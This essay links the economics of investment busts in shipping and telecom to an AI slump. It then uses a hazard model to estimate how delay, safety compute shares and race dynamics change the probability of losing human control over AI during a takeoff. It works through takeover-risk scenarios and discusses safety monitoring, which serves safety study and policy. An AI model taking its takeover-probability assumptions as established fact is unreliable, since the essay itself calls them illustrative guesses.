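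In 2001, a five-year-old ship of a common size rented for $5,325 a day and sold for $14 million. By December 2007, it rented for $61,000 a day and sold for $89 million. Orders for new ships grew from less than 10 percent of the existing fleet in late 2001 to more than 75 percent in August 2008. By 2011, rents and prices had nearly returned to their 2001 levels. An investor who bought in December 2007 lost 76 percent within a year. The financial crisis made that crash worse, but high earnings and heavy building predicted poor returns across the whole period.

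Greenwood and Hanson attribute the pattern to two errors. One is that shipowners overestimate how long unusual demand will last. About 68 percent of a jump in demand remains after a year, but owners behave as if 80 percent will. After three years, when a ship ordered during the jump may only just have arrived, 31 percent remains, compared with the 51 percent owners expected.

Owners also foresee only about half of their rivals' response. In a simple example, ten equal companies see room for 100 new data centers, and each builds enough to fill the gap it thinks the others will leave. Each expects its nine rivals to build half of what they really build. Each therefore builds about 18 and expects 9 from each rival, for a total of roughly 100 (18 + 9 × 9), but together they build about 180.

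The two errors reinforce each other. Owners who overestimated demand but foresaw every new ship would know that rents were going to fall, so they wouldn't pay such high prices. Investors may instead accept lower returns during booms, in which case the building is not a mistake. Greenwood and Hanson doubt this because the predictable return over the next year, compared with a safe investment, ranged from −43 to +16 percent, and few people would knowingly accept the low end of that range.

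AI companies should find it easier than shipowners do to anticipate how much their rivals will build. Hundreds of firms own cargo ships and none has more than a few percent of the fleet, whereas a handful of hyperscalers publish their spending plans every quarter. But hyperscaler executives have said they would rather build too much than too little, so they may knowingly overbuild.

Demand also differs between shipping and AI. Companies ship about the same amount of ore whatever shipping costs, but if the Jevons paradox holds for AI, lower prices could raise total revenue and help pay for the extra capacity. Telecommunications companies hoped for something similar in the late 1990s.

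### The telecom boom of 1996 to 2002

US carriers laid fiber-optic cable across the country believing that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew almost 13-fold a year. Traffic did grow about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, found that from 1997 it roughly doubled each year. Doubling every 100 days for four years would multiply traffic by about 25,000, compared with 16 for doubling every year.

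Odlyzko's *Internet growth* shows that anyone could have used public figures to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. The main US network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months from then until the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet in 2000 the head of the carrier Level 3 still cited the claimed growth rate as proof that the supply of fiber could not keep up.

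Adding capacity did little to create traffic. The Swiss academic network tripled its link to the United States at the end of 1998 and enlarged it nearly fivefold in 2000. Traffic on the link kept growing about 88 percent a year, while capacity grew 165 percent. This was a single link, but Odlyzko describes falling utilization as a general pattern.

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the telecom boom to 1997, after changes in technology and regulation, and the start of the bust to 2000. *Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) reports that prices for long-distance circuits fell 50 to 70 percent a year between 1998 and 2003. If traffic doubles in a year, a 50 percent price drop leaves revenue flat, and a 70 percent drop cuts it by 40 percent. Revenue can therefore shrink even when a forecast of rapid traffic growth is right.

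Flat or shrinking revenue could not support the telecom industry's debt, which had passed $1 trillion worldwide. Some carriers used less than a tenth of their fiber. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) lists WorldCom, Global Crossing and 360networks among those that failed. Capital investment fell by half, and the US industry shed more than 180,000 jobs. People still used telecommunications more each year throughout the bust, as the technical forecast had predicted, but the financial forecast was wrong.

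Global Crossing forecast demand accurately but went bankrupt because it underestimated its competitors. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, recalls from later court cases that the company's plan correctly assumed traffic would double each year. The plan also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea cable, ships and permits, but they succeeded, partly because investors who believed the myth of faster growth financed them. Global Crossing's expansion on land and its accounting added to its troubles.

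Some of the apparent overbuilding in telecom was double counting. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that carriers owned from those they swapped or leased from one another. It finds excessive entry only when it includes the swapped and leased routes, and none in the physical building of networks. Announced AI capacity may also be double counted, because a developer, a cloud company and a lab can each announce the same data center.

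### What would outlast an AI boom

Odlyzko's impression, from talking to people in the industry, is that much of the fiber from around 2000 never carried data, because better fiber came on the market. Carriers had often laid four pipes and pulled cable through only one, and they later used some of the empty pipes for the new fiber. Communications of the ACM likewise describes miles of unused cable from the 1990s in a country where companies are laying more. This evidence weakens the usual consolation that the fiber left after the bust carried the next generation of internet services.

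The buildings, permits and grid connections would be the longest-lasting parts of an AI build-out. They could serve later chips, as the empty pipes carried later fiber, although some buildings would need new cooling. The chips themselves would lose value much sooner.

Anthropic's financing gives a rough idea of how spending divides between chips and longer-lasting buildings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for slightly more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, and $15.2 billion for data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. That is about $34 billion per gigawatt for chips and $11 billion for buildings, so buildings account for only about a quarter of the total. At Alphabet, the lasting share is about a third. These shares are too small to rescue investors after a bust, but a company that buys an empty building with a working power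 connection could avoid years of construction.

### The argument that the build-out cannot pay

In December 2025, the economist Servaas Storm predicted in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that the boom would end in a crash. Storm argued that customers would not pay enough for AI's modest services, especially once Chinese competition lowered prices, and that companies would have to borrow heavily to buy chips that might be obsolete in two or three years. Storm also argued that suppliers of power equipment could not keep up, so building a large data center might take seven years or more instead of two, and that larger models would bring smaller gains and remain unreliable.

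The claims about customers and technology now look weak. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue (its current sales projected over a full year) grew from roughly $9 billion to over $47 billion in the first five months of 2026. Even dcahn, who has warned about the missing revenue since 2023, concedes that AI coding has opened a clearer path to earning it. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a week.

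The claim about slow construction also partly undercuts Storm's conclusion. If companies cannot build the data centers, compute stays scarce and the existing machines keep earning high rents. The argument about debt has held up best. Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that capex will take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026. These companies therefore have to fund any further increase largely by borrowing.

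On the other hand, companies that rent out compute have more customers than they can serve. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that it was "largely sold out through 2027". Its quarterly revenue had grown 168 percent in a year to $3.66 billion. Oracle kept its AI chips 97.9 percent busy and renewed expiring contracts at 20 percent higher prices, according to Thoelcke.

Rising rents for old chips show that companies have not already built too much. Sold-out capacity is much weaker evidence that machines coming online in 2028 will be needed, because capacity is also scarce at the peak of an unjustified boom. Ship rents were more than ten times their 2001 level just before the shipping market collapsed.

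Whether building is justified may also differ between parts of the industry. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) finds solid earnings behind the largest public infrastructure companies, but more fragile valuations among private AI labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects. However, the cloud companies' earnings depend partly on the labs, which are some of their largest customers.

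### What the labs have promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, when it amended its filing to sell shares to the public in November. The total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, EconoTimes reports.

The total overstates how firmly Anthropic is committed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, and that some payments run until 2045. If Anthropic paid the remaining $682 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay $68 billion a year, about equal to its current annual revenue. Over five years, it would pay $136 billion a year, about twice that revenue.

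Anthropic has grown fast enough to make this conceivable. Its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. But quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Most of the company's $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and its operating loss was only $567 million.

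OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. In the third quarter, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, up from a loss of $10.1 billion the quarter before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). It therefore spent about $2 for every dollar it earned. Revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the quarter, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes to demand for its newer models and business products.

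That growth may since have stopped. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. OpenAI had given investors a figure of $70 billion in September, but according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing the $50 billion with Anthropic's revenue therefore makes OpenAI look somewhat smaller than it is.

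### Who has guaranteed the debt

Lenders have financed Anthropic's chips largely because a supplier protects most of the debt. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, protects the lenders of $30 billion of that debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The unprotected lenders, who are also repaid last, get 8.5 percent. Google supports the data center loans in a similar way.

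Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit frontier compute soon. Lenders committed much of this money before Anthropic's revenue took off, and $4.5 billion of it without any guarantee. That is strong evidence that lenders were willing to lend in the first half of 2026, but it doesn't show what they would do after a crash.

The guarantees could also spread losses. In the telecom boom, equipment makers such as Lucent lent carriers money to buy equipment from them. When the carriers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the customers. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could face a large bill just as its chip sales were falling.

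AI's main builders are far stronger financially than the carriers were. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that investment relative to depreciation, the yearly loss in value of existing equipment, has passed its dot-com peak, but that the financing is less fragile than it was then. Hyperscalers have large profits from older businesses, so a write-off that would bankrupt a carrier would mean a few bad years for Alphabet or Microsoft. Oracle, CoreWeave and the labs have less to fall back on.

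### The sell-off of fall 2026

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on November 5 and ended about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

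Chip stocks fell further, with their main index losing a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Another drop on December 4 left the Nasdaq slightly below its November 5 level, Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*.

Investors seem to doubt the financing more than the demand. Oracle and CoreWeave both rely heavily on borrowing, and both had more orders than they could fill. Yet by November 12, Oracle's shares had lost 34 percent since the start of the year and CoreWeave's 23 percent. CoreWeave's shares had gained 31 percent in the week before, after it reported its results.

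Spending forecasts have moved in both directions. Telecompaper reported that in October TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 capex growth at nine cloud companies from 50 to 60 percent. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports that Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending range by $5 billion. But in November the investment strategist Stephanie Link suggested that the world might spend $3–4 trillion on data centers by 2030, down from her earlier projection of $7 trillion. Nine companies alone expect to spend $957 billion in 2026, and four more years at that rate would total $3.8 trillion, so her lower figure implies that spending roughly stops growing.

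So far share prices have fallen, but a bust would also require a sharp fall in investment. Orders and budgets were still rising in the latest reports, and the cuts to forecasts are for later years.

### From share prices to research budgets

Share prices fall first in a bust because investors can sell within seconds. The fall doesn't directly take cash from a company, but it makes raising money more expensive. OpenAI is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any public listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). To raise $50 billion, it would have to sell about 4 percent of the company at that valuation, or about 12 percent if the valuation fell by two thirds.

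Borrowing becomes harder next. Noam describes how lenders lend less when the assets securing their loans lose value, which lowers that value further. Companies like CoreWeave would probably be affected first. Amazon and Microsoft could keep building from their own cash flow, but capex already takes nearly all of it, so their spending could no longer grow much.

Orders fall next, within a few quarters. Companies can stop placing new orders immediately, but may face penalties for cancelling existing ones. Chipmakers and power equipment suppliers suffer most at this stage. In the telecom bust, the equipment industry collapsed while carriers' existing networks kept running.

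Construction would take the longest to slow after a crash. Lenders provided the money for Anthropic's five data center sites before building began, and in at least one case the developer must finish the work. Companies would abandon sites that have no funding yet. Because construction can take up to three years, data centers would still be opening two or three years after the crash.

Compute would therefore keep growing for some time. Suppose capex has doubled every year, machines last five years and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. Capex then drops at once and stays at its lower level:

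| Capex after the crash | Growth of compute in service, first year | Second year | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continues to double | 2.8 times | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Falls by half | 1.44 times | 1.42 times | 1.39 times |
| Falls by three quarters | 1.22 times | 1.24 times | 1.24 times |

Even if investment fell by half, as it did in telecommunications, the amount of compute in service would grow by about 40 percent a year. Old machines wearing out would remove little capacity, because companies bought so much less in earlier years. The calculation leaves out the delay between order and delivery, which would keep growth higher at first. It also assumes that owners keep their machines running and that chips keep improving at the same rate.

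A lab that can no longer raise money to cover its losses comes under pressure to cut its research budget. It can quickly freeze hiring, cancel compute it rents by the month and drop plans for larger training runs, but it cannot easily get out of multi-year compute leases. Stopping experiments on the leased machines would save little because the lab would still owe the rent. It would do better to sell that capacity to customers or, if there are too few, use it for research.

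### What happens to the installed chips

An owner with spare machines will rent them out for anything above their running costs. Suppose a machine costs $100 and, to avoid a loss over its five-year life, must earn $34 a year, including $8 for running costs. Because the owner has already spent the $100, accepting $10 a year in a glut is better than switching the machine off. Rents could therefore fall by about 70 percent before owners switched off many machines.

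If rents fell by 60 percent after a bust, a lab could halve its compute budget and still get 25 percent more compute than before. This helps only labs free to sign new contracts. A lab that had leased chips for five years at boom prices would keep paying those prices unless it could renegotiate, while a rival with few commitments could rent the same chips for much less.

If a lab failed, someone else would probably use its chips. Under Anthropic's financing, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. Telecom networks also passed to new owners when the companies that built them failed. In 2003 a company owned by Singapore's government bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing out of bankruptcy for $250 million, a tiny fraction of what the network had cost.

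Progress at the surviving labs would probably slow less than investment, because the machines from the boom would work for several more years and researchers at failed companies could move to those that remained. It would not be clear for a few years after a bust whether the compute still in service was above Caballero's threshold, meaning that it could keep earning enough to pay for its own replacement.

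The telecom bust also shows the risk of relying too much on cheap leftover capacity. According to Noam, the industry's research and development withered even though transmission capacity had never been cheaper. Equipment makers had done much of that research, and they had lost their customers. AI labs pay their researchers partly with investors' money, so in a bust they could lose staff even while compute was plentiful. Alphabet and Meta would be under less pressure because they can pay for research out of advertising profits, as long as their shareholders still let them.

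## Converting a spending path into time for safety work

If a bust delays a dangerous capability from 2029 to 2031, safety researchers have two more years to work. But if labs and donors cut half of their safety jobs in 2028, the capability could still arrive with less known about how to control it. The safety margin depends on how much people know about safety when AI reaches each level of capability, so extra time helps only if it adds to that knowledge.

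### A model of safety knowledge

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this process over a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the period.

A lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Their shares i, x and s add up to one:

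i + x + s = 1

In the baseline, 45 percent goes to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. The lab's total compute K doubles every six months. Capability advances at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

Because of the exponent of 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed. The term φ(F) represents the help that researchers get from their own models, and it grows tenfold over the takeoff period. At full speed the period takes 18 months, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the capability scale and about three on the second.

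Meanwhile, safety knowledge S builds up:

dS/dt = σ × y(s), with y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (s / 0.05)^0.5

Here σ, about 0.086, is the knowledge that a month of research adds at the baseline share. Half the learning happens without any dedicated compute. The other half depends on the safety share, with diminishing returns, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

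Hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Gan has in mind a loss of human control over AI and writes the hazard as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the danger people face each month from having a model of a given capability in use. The second is the danger from training stronger models, which depends on how much capability the lab gains, not on how long that takes. Safety knowledge reduces both by the factor e^(−S).

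A year of baseline safety research adds 12 × 0.086 ≈ 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later level by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. If a model's hazard would be 10 percent a month with no safety knowledge, it would be 3.6 percent a month after a year of research and 1.3 percent after two.

The cumulative hazard H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest and progress is fastest.

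### What a month of delay is worth

The value of a month is the fall in cumulative hazard, H, from one more month of delay. Gan calculates it by raising a lab's research share slightly and dividing the added hazard by the time saved. At the baseline it is 8.3 percent, meaning that one month of delay lowers H by 0.083.

One month of delay lowers H from 1.386 to 1.303. Since 1 − e^(−1.303) is about 0.73, the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75 to about 73 percent.

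Longer delays lower it much further, though each added month tends to be worth less:

| Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It assumes, "for the sake of example", a takeoff lasting a year and a half with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It assumes this chance would fall to about 40 percent if the government capped each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors.

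Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would achieve the same reduction to 40 percent, and chose σ to produce that result. The factor of 0.36 therefore follows from a guess about how much a year would help. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and the model is not evidence that safety research lowers it.

The value of a month also depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. With a full-speed probability of 25 percent, a month is worth only 1.7 percent and lowers the probability to just under 24 percent.

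### When delay adds risk

Delay also adds risk, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. At the baseline, one more month removes about 10.8 percent of hazard through added knowledge and adds back about 2.6 percent through longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, every month of delay would make a catastrophe more likely. Delay is also less useful in a very fast takeoff. With a takeoff of nine months, longer exposure adds back 6.4 percent, so one more month reduces hazard by less than 5 percent overall.

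The timing of the delay matters too. A short pause helps if σ times the hazard still ahead is greater than the hazard of staying where you are. Gan's baseline numbers give these results for a lab that pauses without adding compute:

| When the pause begins | Hazard removed per month | Hazard added per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of takeoff | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Halfway up the capability scale (month 15) | 9.0% | 5.3% |
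| Three quarters of the way up (month 17) | 5.7% | 18% |

A pause near the end would add risk. By then, the lab has already been through most of the risk that safety knowledge could prevent, and each month with a very capable model is dangerous.

AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view and wants the biggest slowdown late in the takeoff, when AI systems are smart enough to help with safety research and governance. They disagree partly because Gan keeps σ constant, so stronger models never speed up safety research. If σ rose severalfold as models improved, late pauses could be the most valuable. A lab could also take a dangerous model out of use during a pause, which would remove much of the exposure.

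Gan also counts hazard only until the takeoff ends, assuming that a very capable AI still under control could then help keep its successors safe. If hazard continued afterward, rushing through the last few months would avoid less of the danger, and a late pause would look better.

A slump in the next year or two might come before the takeoff begins. AI Futures Project's staff give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates coding, which is roughly Gan's starting point. Exposure adds little risk at that stage, so an extra month could lower the 75 percent to about 72 percent if today's safety research still applies to the later models. If researchers need the later models to learn anything useful, the extra month is worth much less.

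### How much labs spend on safety now

In one of the few recent published figures, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must be lower than 6 percent, because the company also serves customers. If research still took about 60 percent of compute, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, safety took about 3.6 percent of the total. In a second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan reads one frontier lab's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At 73 percent, safety's share would be about 4.4 percent of the total. The 5 percent in Gan's baseline therefore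 looks about right for Anthropic, though the 6 percent estimate covers one week and relies on the company's own view of what counts as safety work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how labs divide their compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee it. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if the industry coordinates on slowing down, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Comparable figures for other labs, or for the share of staff who work on safety, are hard to find.

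Labs also use compute for safety outside research. OpenAI said in August that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring can lower the hazard directly by catching a model that misbehaves today, but it adds to safety knowledge only if researchers learn from what it catches. A lab can therefore spend much more on safety than its research share suggests and still learn slowly.

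Proposals for the research share go much higher. AI Futures Project suggests that the government require at least around 5 percent of all compute to go to safety research at first, and perhaps 25 percent later. Labs would have to publish the results, so they would gain little by passing off capability research as safety work. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

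In Gan's model, raising the safety share helps even without any delay. Doubling it from 5 to 10 percent by reducing the customers' share, with capability research unchanged, would lower the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to about 65 percent. Gan also tested larger transfers from customers that begin early in the takeoff, so that the safety knowledge gained protects more of the period that follows. A plan that gave customers 11.5 percent fewer services than they would otherwise have received during the takeoff lowered the probability to 51 percent without changing when any capability arrived.

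### Three spending paths compared

The same equations can roughly estimate the effects of different spending paths. In a continued boom, a lab's compute quadruples each year, which is Gan's baseline and close to OpenAI's recent growth. With flat spending, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. In a bust, lower rental prices partly make up for smaller budgets, and the lab's compute grows by a factor of perhaps 1.25 a year, about as fast as installed compute would grow if capex fell by three quarters.

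| | Continued boom | Flat spending | Bust with cheap compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth of a lab's compute | 4 times | 1.4 times | 1.25 times |
| Takeoff period | 18 months | 26 months | 28 months |
| Delay gained | None | 8 months | 10 months |
| Catastrophe probability, 5% safety share | 75% | 68% | 66% |
| Catastrophe probability, safety share halved | 82% | 77% | 77% |
| Safety staff and funding | Probably grow | Probably hold steady | Probably shrink |
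| Stored compute for a later jump | Little, since labs use chips as they arrive | Some, if labs move chips from research to customers | Most, in idle or cheaply rented chips |

Applying Gan's model to a slump in this way is only an illustration, because Gan's delays come from a lower research share while compute keeps growing, whereas a slump slows the growth of compute. The calculation also assumes that the slower growth starts on the first day of the takeoff and that nothing else changes.

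Delay from a slump is worth less than delay from a lower research share. A lab could also gain eight months by cutting its research share from 50 to about 13 percent. In the model, that would lower the probability of a catastrophe to about 56 percent, compared with 68 percent for flat spending. A lab that cuts its research share slows down most at the beginning, when its models are least dangerous, and its growing compute then makes up much of the lost speed. A slump hardly slows the lab at first, but by the end the lab moves only half as fast as in the boom, so it spends more months with its most dangerous models.

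Cutting the safety share by a little over 40 percent during a bust would cancel the gain from the bust. Halving it leaves the probability at about 77 percent, slightly worse than in a boom with the usual safety effort. A lab that doubled its safety share during the boom would do slightly better than one that kept its share at 5 percent during the bust.

The delays are very uncertain. Gan assumes that AI increasingly speeds up research, so even if a lab's compute stopped growing, the takeoff would last less than 32 months. If progress instead slowed in proportion to compute, as the strictest reading of past trends implies, flat spending would make the takeoff about four times as long. Fewer people would then doubt that a slump adds time for safety work, but the danger of long exposure would also grow.

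The delay might also come too late to help. A reader commenting on a post by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued that a crash would slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of researchers. Todd agreed that a lasting fall in investment would slow AI a great deal. But he replied that past spending had already "baked in" much of the growth in compute, so further advances might have attracted new money by the time a cut took effect. His reply persuaded the reader that a crash was less likely to start a downward spiral.

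### Stored compute and a later jump

Slower progress can leave compute available for a sudden catch-up. The AI Futures Project calls this compute "dry tinder" and worries that it could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement to slow down fell apart.

The effect could be large if labs keep installing chips during a pause. Suppose a lab stops capability research for two years at the start of the takeoff, while its compute keeps quadrupling every year. When it restarts, it has 16 times as much compute, which makes its research four times as fast. The takeoff then takes about six and a half months instead of 18. The safety research done during the pause is still useful, but people have much less time to react to each new model.

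*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect between countries. In its example, a country that secretly broke a joint pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later, because its compute had kept growing.

Less compute accumulates in a bust than in this case, because companies also build less. If a lab's compute grew by a factor of 1.25 a year for two years and the boom then resumed, the takeoff would still last more than 15 months. The greater risk is probably that one lab acquires a large share of the cheap chips. A company with plenty of cash could rent the capacity that failing competitors gave up and move ahead quickly while others cut their budgets.

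The size of a later jump in research compute also depends on what happens to spare chips during a slump. Labs that rent them to customers could return them to research as contracts end. Chips that wear out or become obsolete add nothing to the jump, so after a long slump, less compute would be available than the idle data centers originally held.

### What a bust could do to safety work

Some of the money for independent safety research comes from people whose wealth would fall with AI shares. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation has been one of the field's largest funders, made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta. Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. If a foundation gives away 5 percent of its assets each year and holds 60 percent of them in AI shares, it would have to cut its giving by 30 percent if those shares lost half their value.

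The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is a precedent. The exchange's charitable fund had supported AI safety research, among other causes. The fund's staff resigned within days, and many grantees never received the money they had been promised. That was partly a case of fraud, so an ordinary fall in AI shares would probably do less damage. Donors can also protect their grants by selling some shares in advance or drawing on savings.

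A nonprofit that kept its funding could even gain from a bust, because cheaper chips would let it buy more compute with the same budget. Laid-off engineers might also be easier to hire, though many would need time to learn the field.

Budgets inside the labs are harder to predict. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is far more than a safety team costs, but with no other income it would cover less than two years of the company's firmer commitments, assuming those were spread evenly over ten years. A lab short of cash would probably first protect the work that brings in customers. That includes some safety work, such as making models more reliable, but research on the risks of future models brings in little revenue.

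A boom in AI spending doesn't guarantee resources for safety work. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the total grew. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, during the boom. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said on resigning that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

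A bust could also make safety advocates lose their credibility. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that AI policy depends on enthusiasm even more than AI investment does. People who work on AI policy have tried to persuade politicians that AI will matter more than most expect, often by citing growing investment and the most impressive test results. If share prices crashed, politicians might conclude that these people had been wrong about the technology too.

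Proposals to guard against catastrophes would be especially vulnerable to a crash because they usually rest on a forecast of fast progress. Leicht sees them as politically weak already, since many on the right object to regulation and many on the left doubt the technology. A crash would give both groups a reason to dismiss the proposals. It could also strengthen a populist backlash against AI that has little to do with the technology's most serious risks.

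Leicht does not expect a crash to stop AI, partly because many researchers care about the work as well as the pay. The danger Leicht sees is that governments would lose interest while labs kept advancing. Leicht thinks it is too late for advocates to start hedging their forecasts, and that doing so would only feed talk of a bubble. After a crash, those who had relied on very optimistic forecasts should, in Leicht's view, keep quiet for a while. Leicht also thinks a crash could help, because policymakers might stop judging AI by the latest product and pay more attention to models that labs use internally.

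The loss of credibility seems a real risk, but probably a smaller one than when Leicht wrote, soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow development down. A fall in share prices could make their warning easier to ignore, but it would not refute the warning, which is based on what they see in their own work.

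### The case that a boom helps safety

A boom might help safety researchers more than a slump would, even though it leaves them less time. Some dangerous behavior may appear only in capable models, so researchers can't study it properly until those models exist. A richer lab can also pay for more experiments, monitoring and staff. Gan's model leaves out much of this benefit because it assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute a lab devotes to it, not on the amount. With a constant 5 percent share, safety researchers have eight times as much compute by the end of the 18-month boom, but in the model they learn no faster.

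AI could also do a growing part of the safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says such a system could also do safety research, but that this does not make very rapid self-improvement desirable.

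Whether this favors a boom depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more. If AI sped up safety and capability research equally, people would have the same safety knowledge at each capability level as before, only sooner. They would also spend fewer months exposed to each model, so the faster path would be somewhat safer. Gan assumes that by the end of the takeoff AI makes capability research ten times as fast but doesn't speed up safety research at all, which is probably too pessimistic about safety.

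Current models seem to help more with capability research than with safety research, because a quick test can often show whether a capability idea worked. Safety researchers often lack such a test, since a model that behaves well in an experiment may behave differently in use. When judging which safety projects are worth doing, models still agree with experienced researchers less often than those researchers agree with one another. This gap may close as models improve, and a lab can also assign more of its automated researchers to safety.

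Larger budgets help only if safety teams get a share of them. A lab that keeps spending 5 percent of its budget on safety while AI greatly speeds up its capability research could spend more on safety every year and still know less about each new model when it arrives. For a boom to widen the safety margin, labs would have to put a much larger share of their new compute and AI labor into safety, or use some of their money to fund delays.

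## Judging whether competing labs would use the extra time

A slump adds time for safety work only if labs don't respond by speeding up capability research. In Gan's model, flat spending stretches the takeoff from 18 months to about 26. But a lab that lost customers would have spare chips, and if it used them to raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of its compute, the takeoff would last about 22 months. At 95 percent, it would last about 20. Whether labs would do this depends on what they gain by finishing before their competitors.

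### The original race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the worry about AI races into an early mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

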